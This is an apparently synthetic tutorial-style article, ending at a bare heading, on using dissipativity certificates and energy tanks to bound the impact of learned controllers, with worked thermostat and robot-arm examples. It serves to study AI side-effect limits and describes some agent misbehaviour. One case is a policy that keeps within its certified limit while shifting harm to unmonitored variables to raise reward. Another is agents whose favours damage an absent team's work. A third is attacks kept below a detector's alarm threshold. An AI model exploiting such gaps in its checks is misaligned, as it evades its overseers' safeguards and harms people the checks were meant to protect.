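# Dissipativity certificates as a way to bound the impact of learned controllers

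## Stored quantity, supplied quantity and what counts as impact

Dissipativity theory is a branch of control engineering about how much of some quantity, typically energy, a system can take in, hold and give back. It rests on the inequality that, over any period, the amount a system stores grows by no more than the amount its surroundings supply. A dissipativity certificate is a proof that a system obeys such an inequality. Engineers use these proofs to show that a machine will settle after a knock, or that a disturbance's effect on a system's output will be no larger than a known multiple of the disturbance.

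An AI agent pursuing one task may change many other things along the way. AI safety researchers call these changes the agent's impact, and they want to limit it without first having to list everything that matters. A dissipativity certificate might provide such a limit, because it already relates a system's outputs to its inputs.

### A heated room

A room with an electric heater and a thermostat can serve as an example. The state, x, is what one must know about the room now to work out its future from future inputs. Here a single number is enough, the room's temperature minus its usual 20 °C. The environment, which engineers call the "plant", is the room itself, meaning the state and the rule by which it changes. The policy, or controller, is the rule that turns observations into actions, in this case thermometer readings into heater settings. A learned controller is a policy, usually a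 neural network, whose parameters come from training. Policy and environment form a closed loop when the policy receives the thermometer readings and the heater it sets warms the room.

Suppose the room changes from one hour to the next like this:

x_{k+1} = 0.9 x_k + 0.1 d_k + u_k

The index k counts hours. The disturbance d_k is the outdoor temperature, again as a difference from its usual value, and u_k is the heater's correction in degrees. If the thermostat applies u_k = −0.1 x_k, the closed loop becomes x_{k+1} = 0.8 x_k + 0.1 d_k. A lasting cold spell of ten degrees eventually lowers the room temperature by five degrees, compared with ten if the heater is stuck at its usual setting.

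Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, divide the problem in the same way for neural network controllers. Their plant receives a disturbance d and a control input u. It returns a measurement to the policy and produces an output e, whose behaviour the engineer wants to guarantee. In the room example, e is x.

### The dissipation inequality

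Jan C. Willems, a Belgian mathematician who worked on the theory of systems, introduced dissipative systems as a general concept in a two-part paper of 1972. In discrete time the condition reads:

S(x_K) − S(x_0) ≤ Σ s(d_k, e_k), with the sum running over k = 0, 1, …, K−1

On the left, x_0 is the initial state and x_K is the state K steps later. The storage function S assigns each state a nonnegative number, analogous to stored energy. On the right, the supply rate s is a function of the input d_k and the output e_k, analogous to incoming power. It is positive when supply flows into the system and negative when it flows out. The inequality must hold for every K. *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (van Waarde, Coulson and Padoan, 2026) puts the one-step version in physical terms: the energy stored at the next instant cannot exceed the energy stored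 now plus the energy that came in. It can be less, because the system may lose energy along the way.

Energy is the model case, but Willems's later tutorial, *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (2007), also lists mass, heat and entropy among the quantities that can flow. One of its examples, similar to the heated room, is a vessel that exchanges heat with its surroundings. The heat flow is the supply rate, the temperature is the storage, and the dissipation inequality holds with equality because energy is conserved. In an electrical circuit, the capacitor and the inductor store energy, and the supply rate is voltage times current. The supplied energy exceeds the increase in stored energy by the heat lost in the resistors.

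The requirement that S be nonnegative is an important part of what dissipativity means. Willems points out that a system whose storage had no lower bound could release an unlimited amount of the supplied quantity, and he reserves the word "dissipative" for systems whose storage is bounded below.

The storage function S and the supply rate s don't have to correspond to anything physical. An engineer chooses s to express a requirement, then looks for an S that satisfies the dissipation inequality. Because of this freedom, the theory might extend to impact, for which no one has identified an energy.

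### Three supply rates

Three choices of s account for most of the applications.

With s = 0 nothing comes in, so the stored quantity can never rise. The storage function is then called a Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who introduced the idea in his 1892 doctoral dissertation. If it is also positive definite, meaning zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, it certifies stability, which means that a state that starts near the resting point stays near it. Without that condition, setting S to zero everywhere would satisfy the inequality but show nothing about stability. In the room, with normal weather, S(x) = 5x² falls to 3.2x² in an hour.

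The choice s = γ²|d|² − |e|² gives a gain bound. Here |d| and |e| are the sizes of the input and the output, and γ is a fixed number. Put this supply rate into the inequality, drop the nonnegative term S(x_K), and rearrange:

Σ |e_k|² ≤ γ² Σ |d_k|² + S(x_0)

Total squared output is at most γ² times total squared input, plus a term for the state in which the system started. For the room, S(x) = 5x² and γ = 0.5 will do. Subtract the hourly growth of S from the hourly supply, and what remains is

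0.25 d² − x² − [5(0.8x + 0.1d)² − 5x²] = 0.8 (x − 0.5d)²

The inequality holds because a square is never negative, and that line of algebra is the whole certificate. If the room starts at its usual temperature and the weather stays ten degrees too cold for a day, the squared input adds up to 2,400 and the squared deviation indoors to at most 600, which is a root-mean-square deviation of at most five degrees. The bound limits the total but only loosely limits peaks. A total of 600 would by itself permit one hour in which the room is 24 degrees off.

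The third choice, s = d·e, multiplies input by output and certifies passivity. It suits pairs of variables whose product is power, such as force and velocity at the handle of a trolley. *Introduction to Passivity-based Control* (Borja and Ortega, 2026) explains the guarantee as meaning that the energy extracted from a system can't exceed what it originally stored plus what its surroundings have supplied. Two passive systems joined in a negative feedback loop also form a passive system. Roboticists build on passivity with energy tanks, which are software that tracks an energy allowance and blocks a robot's action when the allowance runs out.

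### Available storage

How can one tell whether any storage function exists for a chosen supply rate? Imagine starting the system in a state x and choosing the inputs so as to draw out as much supply as possible. The most that anyone can extract is the available storage:

S_a(x) = the supremum of −Σ s(d_k, e_k) over all input sequences and all lengths K, starting from x

The supremum is the smallest number that no attempt exceeds. *The Cesàro Value Iteration* (2025) uses this discrete-time form and restates the result that a system is dissipative, with a bounded storage function, if the available storage is bounded. For continuous time, van der Schaft (2017) proves in *Dissipative Systems Theory* that a system is dissipative if and only if its available storage is finite in every state. The available storage is then itself a storage function, and it is the smallest one if each storage function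 is first shifted so that its lowest value is zero.

With a gain bound, "extracting supply" means producing more squared output than γ² times the squared input. If the heated room starts five degrees too cold and the weather stays ten degrees too cold, the room's temperature doesn't change. Each hour the squared output is 25, while a claimed bound of γ = 0.4 allows only 0.16 × 100 = 16. The surplus of 9 recurs every hour for as long as the cold lasts, so the available storage is infinite and no storage function can support the claim. At γ = 0.5 the surplus disappears, and the available storage is 5x².

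A looser bound is easier to prove. At γ = 0.5, p·x² works as a storage function only when p = 5, whereas at γ = 1 any p from 3 to 34 works. A computer search for a certificate therefore involves a tradeoff between the tightness of the bound and the chance of finding a proof.

### Every trajectory in the set

The room's thermostat cannot apply −0.1x for every x, because a heater's output is limited. If the correction can be at most half a degree an hour, the closed-loop equation holds only while the room is within five degrees of normal. The certificate must therefore specify the states and inputs for which it is valid.

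Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, define dissipativity in this restricted way, on a set of states and a set of disturbances. Their definition has two conditions. A trajectory that starts in the set of states must never leave it, a property that goes by the name of forward invariance, and the dissipation inequality must hold along the trajectory. The proof that both conditions hold needs only facts about a single step:

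1. For every state in the set and every allowed disturbance, show that the next state is also in the set.
2. For the same states and disturbances, show that S grows in one step by no more than s.
3. By step 1 and induction, the trajectory stays in the set for ever, so step 2 applies at each moment. Add up the one-step inequalities. The intermediate values of S cancel, and the inequality for K steps is left.

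For the room, suppose the indoor deviation starts at no more than five degrees and the outdoor deviation never exceeds ten. The next indoor deviation is at most 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 degrees, so it stays within the set at every step. This gives the limit on peaks that the gain bound lacked. The limit holds for a steady frost, a heatwave or a temperature that jumps up and down each hour, without simulating any of them, because the argument assumes only that the outdoor deviation stays within ten degrees.

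Each test runs the loop from one chosen starting temperature with one weather record. Ten thousand simulated winters therefore establish the inequality only for those winters. With a simple thermostat, it might be reasonable to interpolate between them. Interpolation is less justified with a neural network, because networks from standard reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) are sensitive to their inputs and may behave unexpectedly, as Junnarkar and colleagues noted in 2024.

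The proof requires a model and covers only systems that fit the model's equations, so it does not apply to a room whose window is draughtier than they allow. Recorded data do not easily remove the need for a model, at least for linear systems. Van Waarde and colleagues found that a record of inputs and outputs can certify a gain bound or passivity only if it is rich enough to identify the system uniquely, and therefore to provide a model.

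### Impact, side effects and baselines

What AI safety researchers call side effects result from an incomplete objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and no one can list every breakable thing. An objective that mentions only one part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major damage for a tiny gain. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the current state of the world partly reflects what people want.

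Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect more narrowly, as a disruption that the agent's objective did not require. For example, a robot causes a side effect if it breaks a vase it could have walked around, but not if it breaks eggs to make an omelette. The distinction is sensible, but it makes measurement harder, because a count of everything that changed also includes the changes the objective required.

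Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a model in which people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. They proved that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises for a while and then falls below where it started, and the same happens with any other pair of rewarded attributes. Under certain conditions, chiefly that the omitted attributes can fall far enough, the loss can exceed any given amount. The result assumes that the agent keeps optimising until it converges. A weaker agent might stop while total value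 is still higher than at the start, but it would be odd to rely on that as agents improve.

Writing down the full objective would remedy this, but it is difficult even for designers with definite preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains that these designers could in principle specify their preferences exactly given enough time, but until they do that work, they are uncertain which specification is right. Limiting impact is less demanding because designers only need to require that changes stay small, without having to judge each one.

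A limit on impact can also block large benefits. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein suppose that an asteroid is heading for Earth and that people ask a single low-impact AI to aim the laser that would deflect it. The limit stops the AI from helping, because saving the planet is a very large effect.

Measuring an agent's impact requires a baseline, a course of events to compare its effects with. Naiff and Goel (2023) review three candidates in *Low-impact agency*. The first is the state of the world when the agent started. An agent held to that baseline has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. In one of Krakovna's experiments, an agent penalized for losing access to its starting state took a dish of sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt for no reward. The second is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This baseline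 can lead an agent to offset its own effects, even beneficial ones. Krakovna's agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back so that it would break as it would have done anyway. The third compares each action with doing nothing from then on, which works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. For example, a self-driving car that stops steering in a bend will crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent then receives no penalty for damage that inaction would also have caused. A baseline such as "keep following the road" would be better, but it is hard to define without reference to the task.

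Once a baseline is chosen, someone still has to choose how to measure distance from it. Amodei and colleagues ask whether a spinning fan is a constant environment or a constantly changing one; the answer depends on how one represents the state. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that notices its actions will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, the death of every human would be trivial by comparison. Proposals such as relative reachability and attainable utility therefore measure changes in what an agent could still achieve. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that existing impact measures require the agent's surroundings to be observable, which open-ended environments are not.

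Most of these proposals turn the measure into a penalty in the agent's reward, which discourages impact but does not cap it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours for one another, and some of the favours were traps that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harm cut the share of traps that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The method gives no upper bound on the damage with other agents or other favours. Amodei and colleagues had hoped to prevent incidental harm or at least to bound it, and they mention giving an agent a "budget" of impact.

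Control engineers already separate the objective from the constraint. In the 2024 method of Junnarkar and colleagues, training maximises the reward subject to a hard dissipativity requirement, which cannot be relaxed in exchange for more reward.

Suppose the heated room shares a wall with a neighbour's flat, and some of the heat leaks through. The thermostat's objective does not account for the neighbour. Let d be the heater's corrections, and let e be the difference between the neighbour's temperature and what it would have been had the heater stayed at its usual setting. A gain bound from d to e would cap the total disturbance next door at a known multiple of the heater's activity, whatever policy the training produced. Here the equations are simple and the baseline is easy to compute, but neither is true for vases, the well-being of a community or an absent team's work. Can a storage function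 and a supply rate still be used to express a limit on impact in those cases, and can anyone prove that a trained policy keeps to it?

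## Writing an impact limit as a supply rate

Most published certificates for neural network controllers bound the effect of an outside disturbance on the controlled system. In the 2024 method of Junnarkar and colleagues, the supply rate depends on the disturbance d and the performance output e, but not on the policy's action u. Their 2026 method does the same, as does *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021), which bounds the gain from a disturbance to a performance output. An impact limit must instead bound the effect of the policy's own action, so its supply rate needs u as an input.

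A controller with a better certificate of the usual kind can even have a larger impact. Suppose the heated room gets a stronger heater and the control law changes from u_k = −0.1 x_k to u_k = −0.9 x_k. The closed loop becomes x_{k+1} = 0.1 d_k, and the gain from weather to room temperature falls from 0.5 to 0.1. In a lasting cold spell of ten degrees, the room is now only one degree too cold. But the heater adds 0.9 degrees every hour instead of 0.5, and more heat leaks through the wall to the neighbour.

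An engineer can limit impact by proving a bound for the environment alone, metering the policy's input to it, or proving a bound for the policy and environment together. Each option requires different knowledge of the policy and the environment.

### Formulation A: a gain bound on the environment

Leave the policy out and treat its action as an arbitrary input to the environment. From here on, e stands for the protected output, meaning the environment variables whose change the limit should bound. With the supply rate s = γ²|u|² − |e|², a certificate for the environment gives

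Σ |e_k|² ≤ γ² Σ |u_k|² + S(x_0)

The inequality holds for every sequence of actions, so it holds for any policy, including one that reacts to its observations or pursues an unintended goal. Retraining the policy does not affect the proof. If no action is larger than m, the total squared change over K steps is at most γ²m²K plus the starting term.

We need to know only that the policy's actions stay within m, which a filter can enforce. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats the learned policy as a black box and replaces each action it proposes with the nearest one in a permitted set. In that paper the permitted set depends on the current state, whereas a plain limit on action size permits every action no larger than m. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) builds a similar restriction into the learning problem.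 The learner may choose only from a fixed family of controller gains, all of which make the same set of states forward invariant.

The environment needs much more work, because someone must have a model of how actions reach e that is valid on the whole set of states in question. Van Waarde and colleagues found that data can certify a gain bound only if the data identify the system. A log from before the agent was switched on contains no actions, so it can't be used to determine how strongly the environment responds to them. Someone must first act on the environment in enough different ways to measure that response.

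Engineers can also train a neural network to model the environment. In *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Luong and Moon (2026) constrain the network's weights so that the model satisfies a dissipation inequality throughout training. They tested the method on a mass-spring-damper and on robot arms, which had already been proved dissipative. Such a model does not justify an impact limit for an environment that nobody has analysed, because the constraint makes the model dissipative whether or not the environment is.

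Control theorists have argued for this kind of guarantee in AI. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, and suggests guaranteed input-output gains as one way to describe how the layers affect each other. However, no paper appears to have proposed dissipativity by name as an impact measure.

The most similar work is on the security of control systems. In *Efficiently Computing the Cyclic Output-to-Output Gain*, Arnström and Teixeira (2025) study a metric for the most damage an attacker can do to a linear system while an anomaly detector's signal stays below a set size. In the sign convention used here, its supply rate is γ|y_r|² − |y_p|², where y_r is the detector's signal and y_p is the damage. Replacing y_r with the attacker's input u gives the ordinary worst-case gain from input to output, and if the attacker is also replaced with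 a learned policy, the result is formulation A. The original version might also be useful, because it would bound how much a policy can change before a monitor raises an alarm. However, that bound does not always exist. The cyclic version of the metric, which requires the system to end at rest, is infinite for one attack on the actuators of a system of four water tanks.

### Formulation B: a metered port

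A port is an input-output pair through which two systems exchange supply, such as the force u and the velocity y at the point where a robot grips an object. Suppose the environment is passive at this port, with storage function S, and a meter adds up the energy the policy delivers. As long as the total never exceeds a budget E, the stored energy satisfies

S(x_K) ≤ S(x_0) + E

This gives an impact limit only if a large change in e requires a large storage, for example if S(x) ≥ c|e|² for some positive number c. Then c|e_K|² ≤ S(x_0) + E at every moment.

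For a trolley held in place by a spring of stiffness 100 newtons per metre, the storage is the spring's elastic energy plus the trolley's kinetic energy. If the trolley starts at rest and the policy may deliver up to two joules, the spring can stretch by at most 20 centimetres, because ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2. This limit holds however long or hard the policy pushes. It bounds the peak stretch, which a gain bound limits only loosely.

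The engineer needs measurements at the port but no knowledge of the policy. The model of the environment does not have to be accurate, because the answer does not depend on the trolley's mass or friction and requires only a lower bound on the stiffness. But the environment must be passive, and the policy must act only through the metered port. If the robot can also send a message to a second robot, the budget does not count what the second robot does.

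The starting storage S(x_0) also matters. A one-kilogram vase on a shelf a metre high already stores about ten joules, and a nudge that takes almost no energy will release them. The inequality still holds, because S(x_0) includes those ten joules, but it permits the vase to break. Similarly, a policy can press a switch and have a power station supply the rest of the energy. The impact "budget" that Amodei and colleagues had in mind would have to cover such cases, and an energy budget covers them only if the energy is metered at the right port. Energy tanks, the software that does the metering, can enforce the total but don't determine which port to meter.

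### Formulation C: one proof for policy and environment

A proof can also treat the policy and the environment as a single system. The action is then an internal signal again, and the inputs are the things that prompt the policy to act, such as the weather. To express impact, run a second copy of the environment beside the first, with the same disturbance but with a baseline action ū in place of the policy's. Write x̄ and ē for the state and protected output of this copy. The joint state is the pair (x, x̄), and the supply rate is

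s = γ²|d|² − |e − ē|²

The smallest possible γ is 0.5 for the heated room with its original thermostat, when the baseline is a heater stuck at its usual setting. In a ten-degree frost, the thermostat keeps the room five degrees warmer than the stuck heater would. The definition of dissipativity that Junnarkar and colleagues gave in 2026 allows the state to be any list of variables, so the state can include a copy of the room with the stuck heater.

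A joint proof can be based on how the policy behaves. The thermostat does nothing in normal weather, so if the room starts at its usual temperature, the joint certificate allows no impact then. Under formulation A, the limit would allow the heater's full correction of half a degree every hour, whatever the weather.

When d = 0, the supply rate is −|e − ē|², which is never positive. If both copies start in the same state, the storage starts at zero and can't go lower, so e must always equal ē. A robot that has to carry a box across the room while d = 0 will therefore fail the condition if the box is part of e. The designer can avoid this by counting the instruction to carry the box as part of d. The certificate then limits the change per unit of instruction, and the designer has to decide how to measure the size of an instruction.

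Formulation C also requires the most knowledge of the policy, including its weights and structure. In 2024 Junnarkar and colleagues modelled the network as a linear system joined to its activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside it. They used only general facts about these functions, chiefly that each one's output lies between zero and its input, which is true of the common choices ReLU and tanh. They modelled the plant as a linear system joined to an uncertain block that satisfies a known quadratic constraint. A solver for matrix inequalities, or a search over states, can then check the dissipation inequality, but the check must be repeated whenever the weights change.

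### Adding the baseline

The bounds in formulations A and B measure e from a fixed point. A policy would therefore have to answer for everything that moves e, including other people's actions. Impact is a difference between two courses of events, and incremental dissipativity is the version of the theory that deals with such differences. Koelewijn, Weiland and Tóth (2024), in *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, define it by a dissipation inequality on any two trajectories of the same system. The storage function depends on both states, and the supply rate on both inputs and both outputs. For an impact limit, one trajectory is what happens under the policy and the other is the baseline:

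S(x_K, x̄_K) − S(x_0, x̄_0) ≤ Σ (γ²|u_k − ū_k|² − |e_k − ē_k|²)

If both trajectories start in the same state, S(x_0, x̄_0) is zero, and therefore

Σ |e_k − ē_k|² ≤ γ² Σ |u_k − ū_k|²

The difference the policy makes is at most γ times its departure from the baseline action, with both measured as the square root of a sum of squares. Outside disturbances are the same in both trajectories, so they do not add to this bound.

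Like the penalties in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, this inequality has a baseline, ē, and a measure of deviation, the squared difference. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds a scale λ, which sets how much reward the agent gives up to avoid a unit of deviation. The certificate has no λ, and its bound holds at any level of reward.

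Because the inequality covers every pair of trajectories, one certificate works for any baseline that someone can write down. For a self-driving car, the baseline could be a simple lane-keeping controller. Lindner and colleagues mention hand-designed safe policies of this sort, but warn that they take time to build and are not always feasible.

The certificate also treats offsetting differently. Suppose the limit is an allowance for the sum of |u_k − ū_k|². Krakovna's agent, which rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt, would use up allowance both times, because both actions depart from doing nothing. It would gain nothing under the limit by restoring the baseline. The drawback is that useful offsetting uses up allowance just the same, as closing the front door would in an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss. Their agent leaves the house to go shopping and should close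 the door behind it, because otherwise the wind may knock over a vase inside.

A cumulative limit has to keep the original baseline running. Some impact penalties instead restart the baseline from the current state at every step. The inequality would then bound the later effects of only one action at a time, and a thousand small actions could each satisfy the inequality and still add up to a large change.

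For linear systems, the incremental inequality is no harder to satisfy than the ordinary one, as *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes. For nonlinear systems it is a stronger requirement. The ordinary inequality compares trajectories only with an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays if undisturbed. If the baseline is to leave a resting environment alone, that comparison is enough. *Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization* (2009) defines an intermediate measure, a gain along a single nominal trajectory with zero input, for inputs up to a given size. The gain is a maximum over all such inputs, so a numerical search that misses the worst one will underestimate it.

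Some very ordinary devices lack the full incremental property. In *On the incremental form of dissipativity*, Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni (2022) point out that a capacitor is not incrementally passive if its voltage is a nonlinear function of its charge. Suppose two identical capacitors start where the voltage curve is flat. Adding a little extra charge to one of them takes little incremental supply, because the two voltages hardly differ. The same current then drives both to a steep part of the curve, where removing the extra charge returns more supply because the voltage difference is larger. This cycle can be repeated forever, so the available storage is infinite. The capacitor can still be passive in the ordinary sense, so an energy budget may work when the baseline is at rest but fail when it moves.

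Chaotic environments are worse. Lindner and colleagues explain that any action in them leads to a state quite unlike the baseline, and that an agent with an impact penalty either stops acting or has a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. A brief action can cause a difference that never dies out, in which case the sum of squared differences grows without limit and no finite γ exists. The search for a certificate then fails, though the designer can at least treat the failure as a warning.

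### A worked example

Let x be the temperature of the neighbour's flat, as a difference from its usual value, and let u be the temperature of the shared wall, which the policy controls by heating its own side. Each hour

x_{k+1} = 0.9 x_k + 0.1 u_k, with e = x

Let Δ = x − x̄ be the difference the policy makes next door, and let v = u − ū be the difference between its action and the baseline action. Subtracting the baseline equation from the actual one gives Δ_{k+1} = 0.9 Δ_k + 0.1 v_k. A weather term would have cancelled if the equations had included one.

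Try the storage function S = pΔ², with p still to be chosen. The one-step inequality is

p(0.9Δ + 0.1v)² − pΔ² ≤ γ²v² − Δ²

Move everything to the right and collect terms:

(0.19p − 1)Δ² − 0.18p Δv + (γ² − 0.01p)v² ≥ 0

This must hold for all Δ and v. The coefficients form a symmetric 2×2 matrix with 0.19p − 1 and γ² − 0.01p on the diagonal and −0.09p in the other two places. The expression is never negative if and only if both diagonal entries and the determinant are at least zero. For γ = 1 the determinant is

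(0.19p − 1)(1 − 0.01p) − 0.0081p² = −0.01(p − 10)²

It is negative for every p except 10, where it is zero. So S = 10Δ² certifies γ = 1, and no other multiple of Δ² does. With p = 10, the expression above becomes 0.9(Δ − v)², which is never negative. If the baseline is the neighbour's usual temperature, Δ is x and the storage function is 10x². No smaller γ is possible, because a wall that stays one degree too warm eventually makes the flat one degree too warm.

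If the policy holds the wall two degrees above the baseline for five hours, the supply from the actions is 5 × 2² = 20. The storage after five hours can't exceed this, so 10Δ² ≤ 20 and |x − x̄| ≤ √2, or about 1.41 degrees. The true deviation is 2(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.82 degrees.

The gap can be explained exactly. Of the 20 units, 6.7 are in storage after five hours, the output term −Δ² accounts for 1.0, and the remaining 12.3 are the sum of the squares 0.9(Δ − v)². This loss is large at first, when the wall is two degrees too warm and the flat has barely changed. The certificate must also cover an action so slow that the flat keeps up with the wall, and for that action the loss would vanish.

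To bound the peak difference more tightly, one can drop the output term and use the supply rate s = v²/19 with S = Δ². The inequality holds because its two sides differ by 0.19(Δ − 9v/19)², which is never negative. The bound after five hours is then √(20/19), or about 1.03 degrees. Both versions give loose bounds over long periods. If the wall stays two degrees too warm for 100 hours, S = 10Δ² allows a difference of 6.3 degrees. Forward invariance gives a tighter bound, showing that the difference can never exceed two degrees, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.

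The example depends on the factor 0.9, which makes the effect fade. If the factor is 1, whatever the policy does next door is permanent. The first entry of the matrix is then −1 for every p, and no γ works, because a single small action leaves a constant difference whose squares add up to infinity. This is a serious limitation, since permanent changes are often the ones people most want to limit. A supply rate without squares still works. With S = |Δ| and s = 0.1|v|, the dissipation inequality holds and limits the permanent change to a tenth of the total action.

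That helps when permanent damage varies in amount, but some damage is all or nothing, such as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) therefore bounds the probability that an AI agent using software tools takes an irreversible action before its task ends. Like formulation A, this bound does not depend on the policy. The paper tests one filter, built from a scripted agent's logs, on that agent and on three language models.

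### Choosing the protected output

The mathematics works for any function e, so the designer, a regulator or the people living nearby must choose one, and the certificate's value depends mostly on that choice. The system could also ask a human overseer which features of the environment it may change, as in work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that Lindner and colleagues describe. Lindner and colleagues also warn that very detailed features can mislead an impact measure, and that an advanced agent might change how it represents the world. A certificate avoids the second problem because e is a fixed function in the engineer's model and does not change as the policy learns.

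The squared difference |e − ē|² counts improvement and damage alike. Heat leaking into a neighbour's cold flat counts as impact even if the neighbour welcomes it. A designer who knows which direction is bad can define e to include only changes in that direction, but is then specifying preferences, which an impact limit was supposed to make unnecessary. The one-sided measure also has a kink at zero, which makes the inequality harder to prove with standard solvers.

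The certificate does not limit the impact on a variable that nobody listed. If we add the temperature z of a stairwell to the example, with z_{k+1} = 0.9 z_k + 5 u_k, the proof for the neighbour's flat still holds and γ is still 1. But the same five hours of heating that warm that flat by 0.82 degrees warm the stairwell by 41 degrees.

A cap on the size of the action, as in formulation A, also limits the effect on omitted places such as the stairwell, though nobody has calculated by how much. A joint certificate for the neighbour's flat doesn't limit that effect, so if heat in the stairwell happens to increase the policy's training reward, the policy can stay within its limit for the flat and send the heat to the stairwell instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes suggests that a strong optimiser would do this.

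*Towards a New Impact Measure* sets the standard that an advanced agent should be unable to find any kind of change that the measure misses. It adds that an agent with bad aims could still do small bad things within even a perfect limit. No finite list of variables is likely to meet that standard, and adding variables can loosen the bounds on those already listed. With both temperatures in e, the smallest γ rises from 1 to about 50, and the bound for the neighbour's flat becomes useless. Dividing z by 50 before including it brings γ down to √2, but then a 50-degree rise in the stairwell counts the same as a one-degree rise next door. A separate certificate for each variable avoids this conversion but requires a separate proof for each one.

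## Limiting the energy a policy can inject while it runs

A designer who sets an energy budget, as in formulation B, doesn't have to list every temperature or position that matters or convert them to a common unit. A robot usually has to deliver energy to an object to push, lift or break it, and an energy tank can meter that energy as it leaves the motors. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 2006 paper on remotely operated robots and lists later uses in surgery, rehabilitation and flying robots. Since 2023, researchers have also applied energy tanks to learned policies.

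### The robot's two ports

A robot arm stores mechanical energy E, which consists of the kinetic energy of its moving parts and the potential energy of its weight and springs. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, start from the arm's power balance:

dE/dt = w·q̇ + F·ẋ − friction loss

Here q is the list of joint angles and q̇ their velocities, w is the list of motor torques, ẋ is the velocity of the hand, and F is the force the surroundings exert on the hand. The power entering through the motor port is w·q̇, and the power entering through the contact port is F·ẋ. When the arm pushes a door open, F points against the movement, so F·ẋ is negative and energy flows from the arm to the door.

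The policy acts only through the motor port but affects its surroundings at the contact port. Its effect there depends on objects and people that may not have been modelled. Although the arm is passive at the contact port when the motors are off, a policy driving the motors can keep adding energy, for example by shaking a held object harder and harder.

### How the tank works

The tank is a number in the control software, e_k, which records how many joules the policy may still use. Zanella and colleagues update it as follows:

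1. Before the task, the designer sets the initial budget e_0.
2. At each control step the policy chooses torques w_k, and the motors hold them constant until the next step. The software then reads the joint angles and calculates the motors' work, w_k·(q_{k+1} − q_k).
3. If the work is positive, the software subtracts it from the tank. If the work is negative, as when the motors brake a falling load, the level stays the same.
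4. When the level falls to a small threshold near zero, the software replaces the policy's torques with zero.

Suppose the budget is one joule and a torque of 4 newton-metres turns a joint by 0.05 radians. The motor has done 0.2 joules of work, so 0.8 joules remain in the tank. If something then pushes the joint back by 0.03 radians against the same torque, the motor absorbs 0.12 joules, but the tank stays at 0.8. Many earlier tanks would add the absorbed energy back. Zanella and colleagues left out this refill because many machines can't recover such energy, and because they wanted the tank's level to show how much energy the task had used so far.

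The calculation in step 2 is exact, however long the control step lasts, because the work done by a constant torque is the torque times the angle turned. It requires position sensors at the motors, but not the arm's mass or any information about what the arm is touching.

To see why the tank makes the arm passive at the contact port, write C_k for the energy that enters through contact during one step and R_k for the friction loss. Then

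E_{k+1} − E_k = w_k·(q_{k+1} − q_k) + C_k − R_k

e_{k+1} − e_k = −max(0, w_k·(q_{k+1} − q_k))

Add the two lines. Positive motor work cancels, negative motor work remains as a loss, and R_k is never negative. Therefore

(E_{k+1} + e_{k+1}) − (E_k + e_k) ≤ C_k

This is a dissipation inequality with storage function E + e and the contact energy as its supply. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses w_k or what the arm touches, so the inequality holds for any policy in any surroundings.

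Summed over the whole run, the inequality limits the energy the arm delivers to its surroundings to E_0 + e_0, where e_0 is the budget and E_0 is the arm's initial mechanical energy, measured from its lowest possible value. An arm that starts in a raised position can therefore deliver more energy than the budget. The cut-off may even cause this, since a raised arm with zero torque will fall.

The software checks the tank's level before each step but subtracts the work afterwards, so the last step can use more energy than the tank has left. The threshold should therefore be at least the most energy one step can use. In practice, tanks can also exceed the passivity limit slightly. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) compared a one-joule tank with another method and reports that the arm with the tank gave out 0.036 joules more than passivity allows during initialization.

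Califano and colleagues show that designers can't avoid the cut-off by defining the tank's energy as an exponential function, which never reaches zero, though some have tried. If a tank holding one joule pushes a one-kilogram mass with a force of one newton, the joule is gone after about 1.4 seconds, whichever function defines the energy. With the exponential function, the tank's internal variable reaches minus infinity at that moment.

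### Why the arm should be passive

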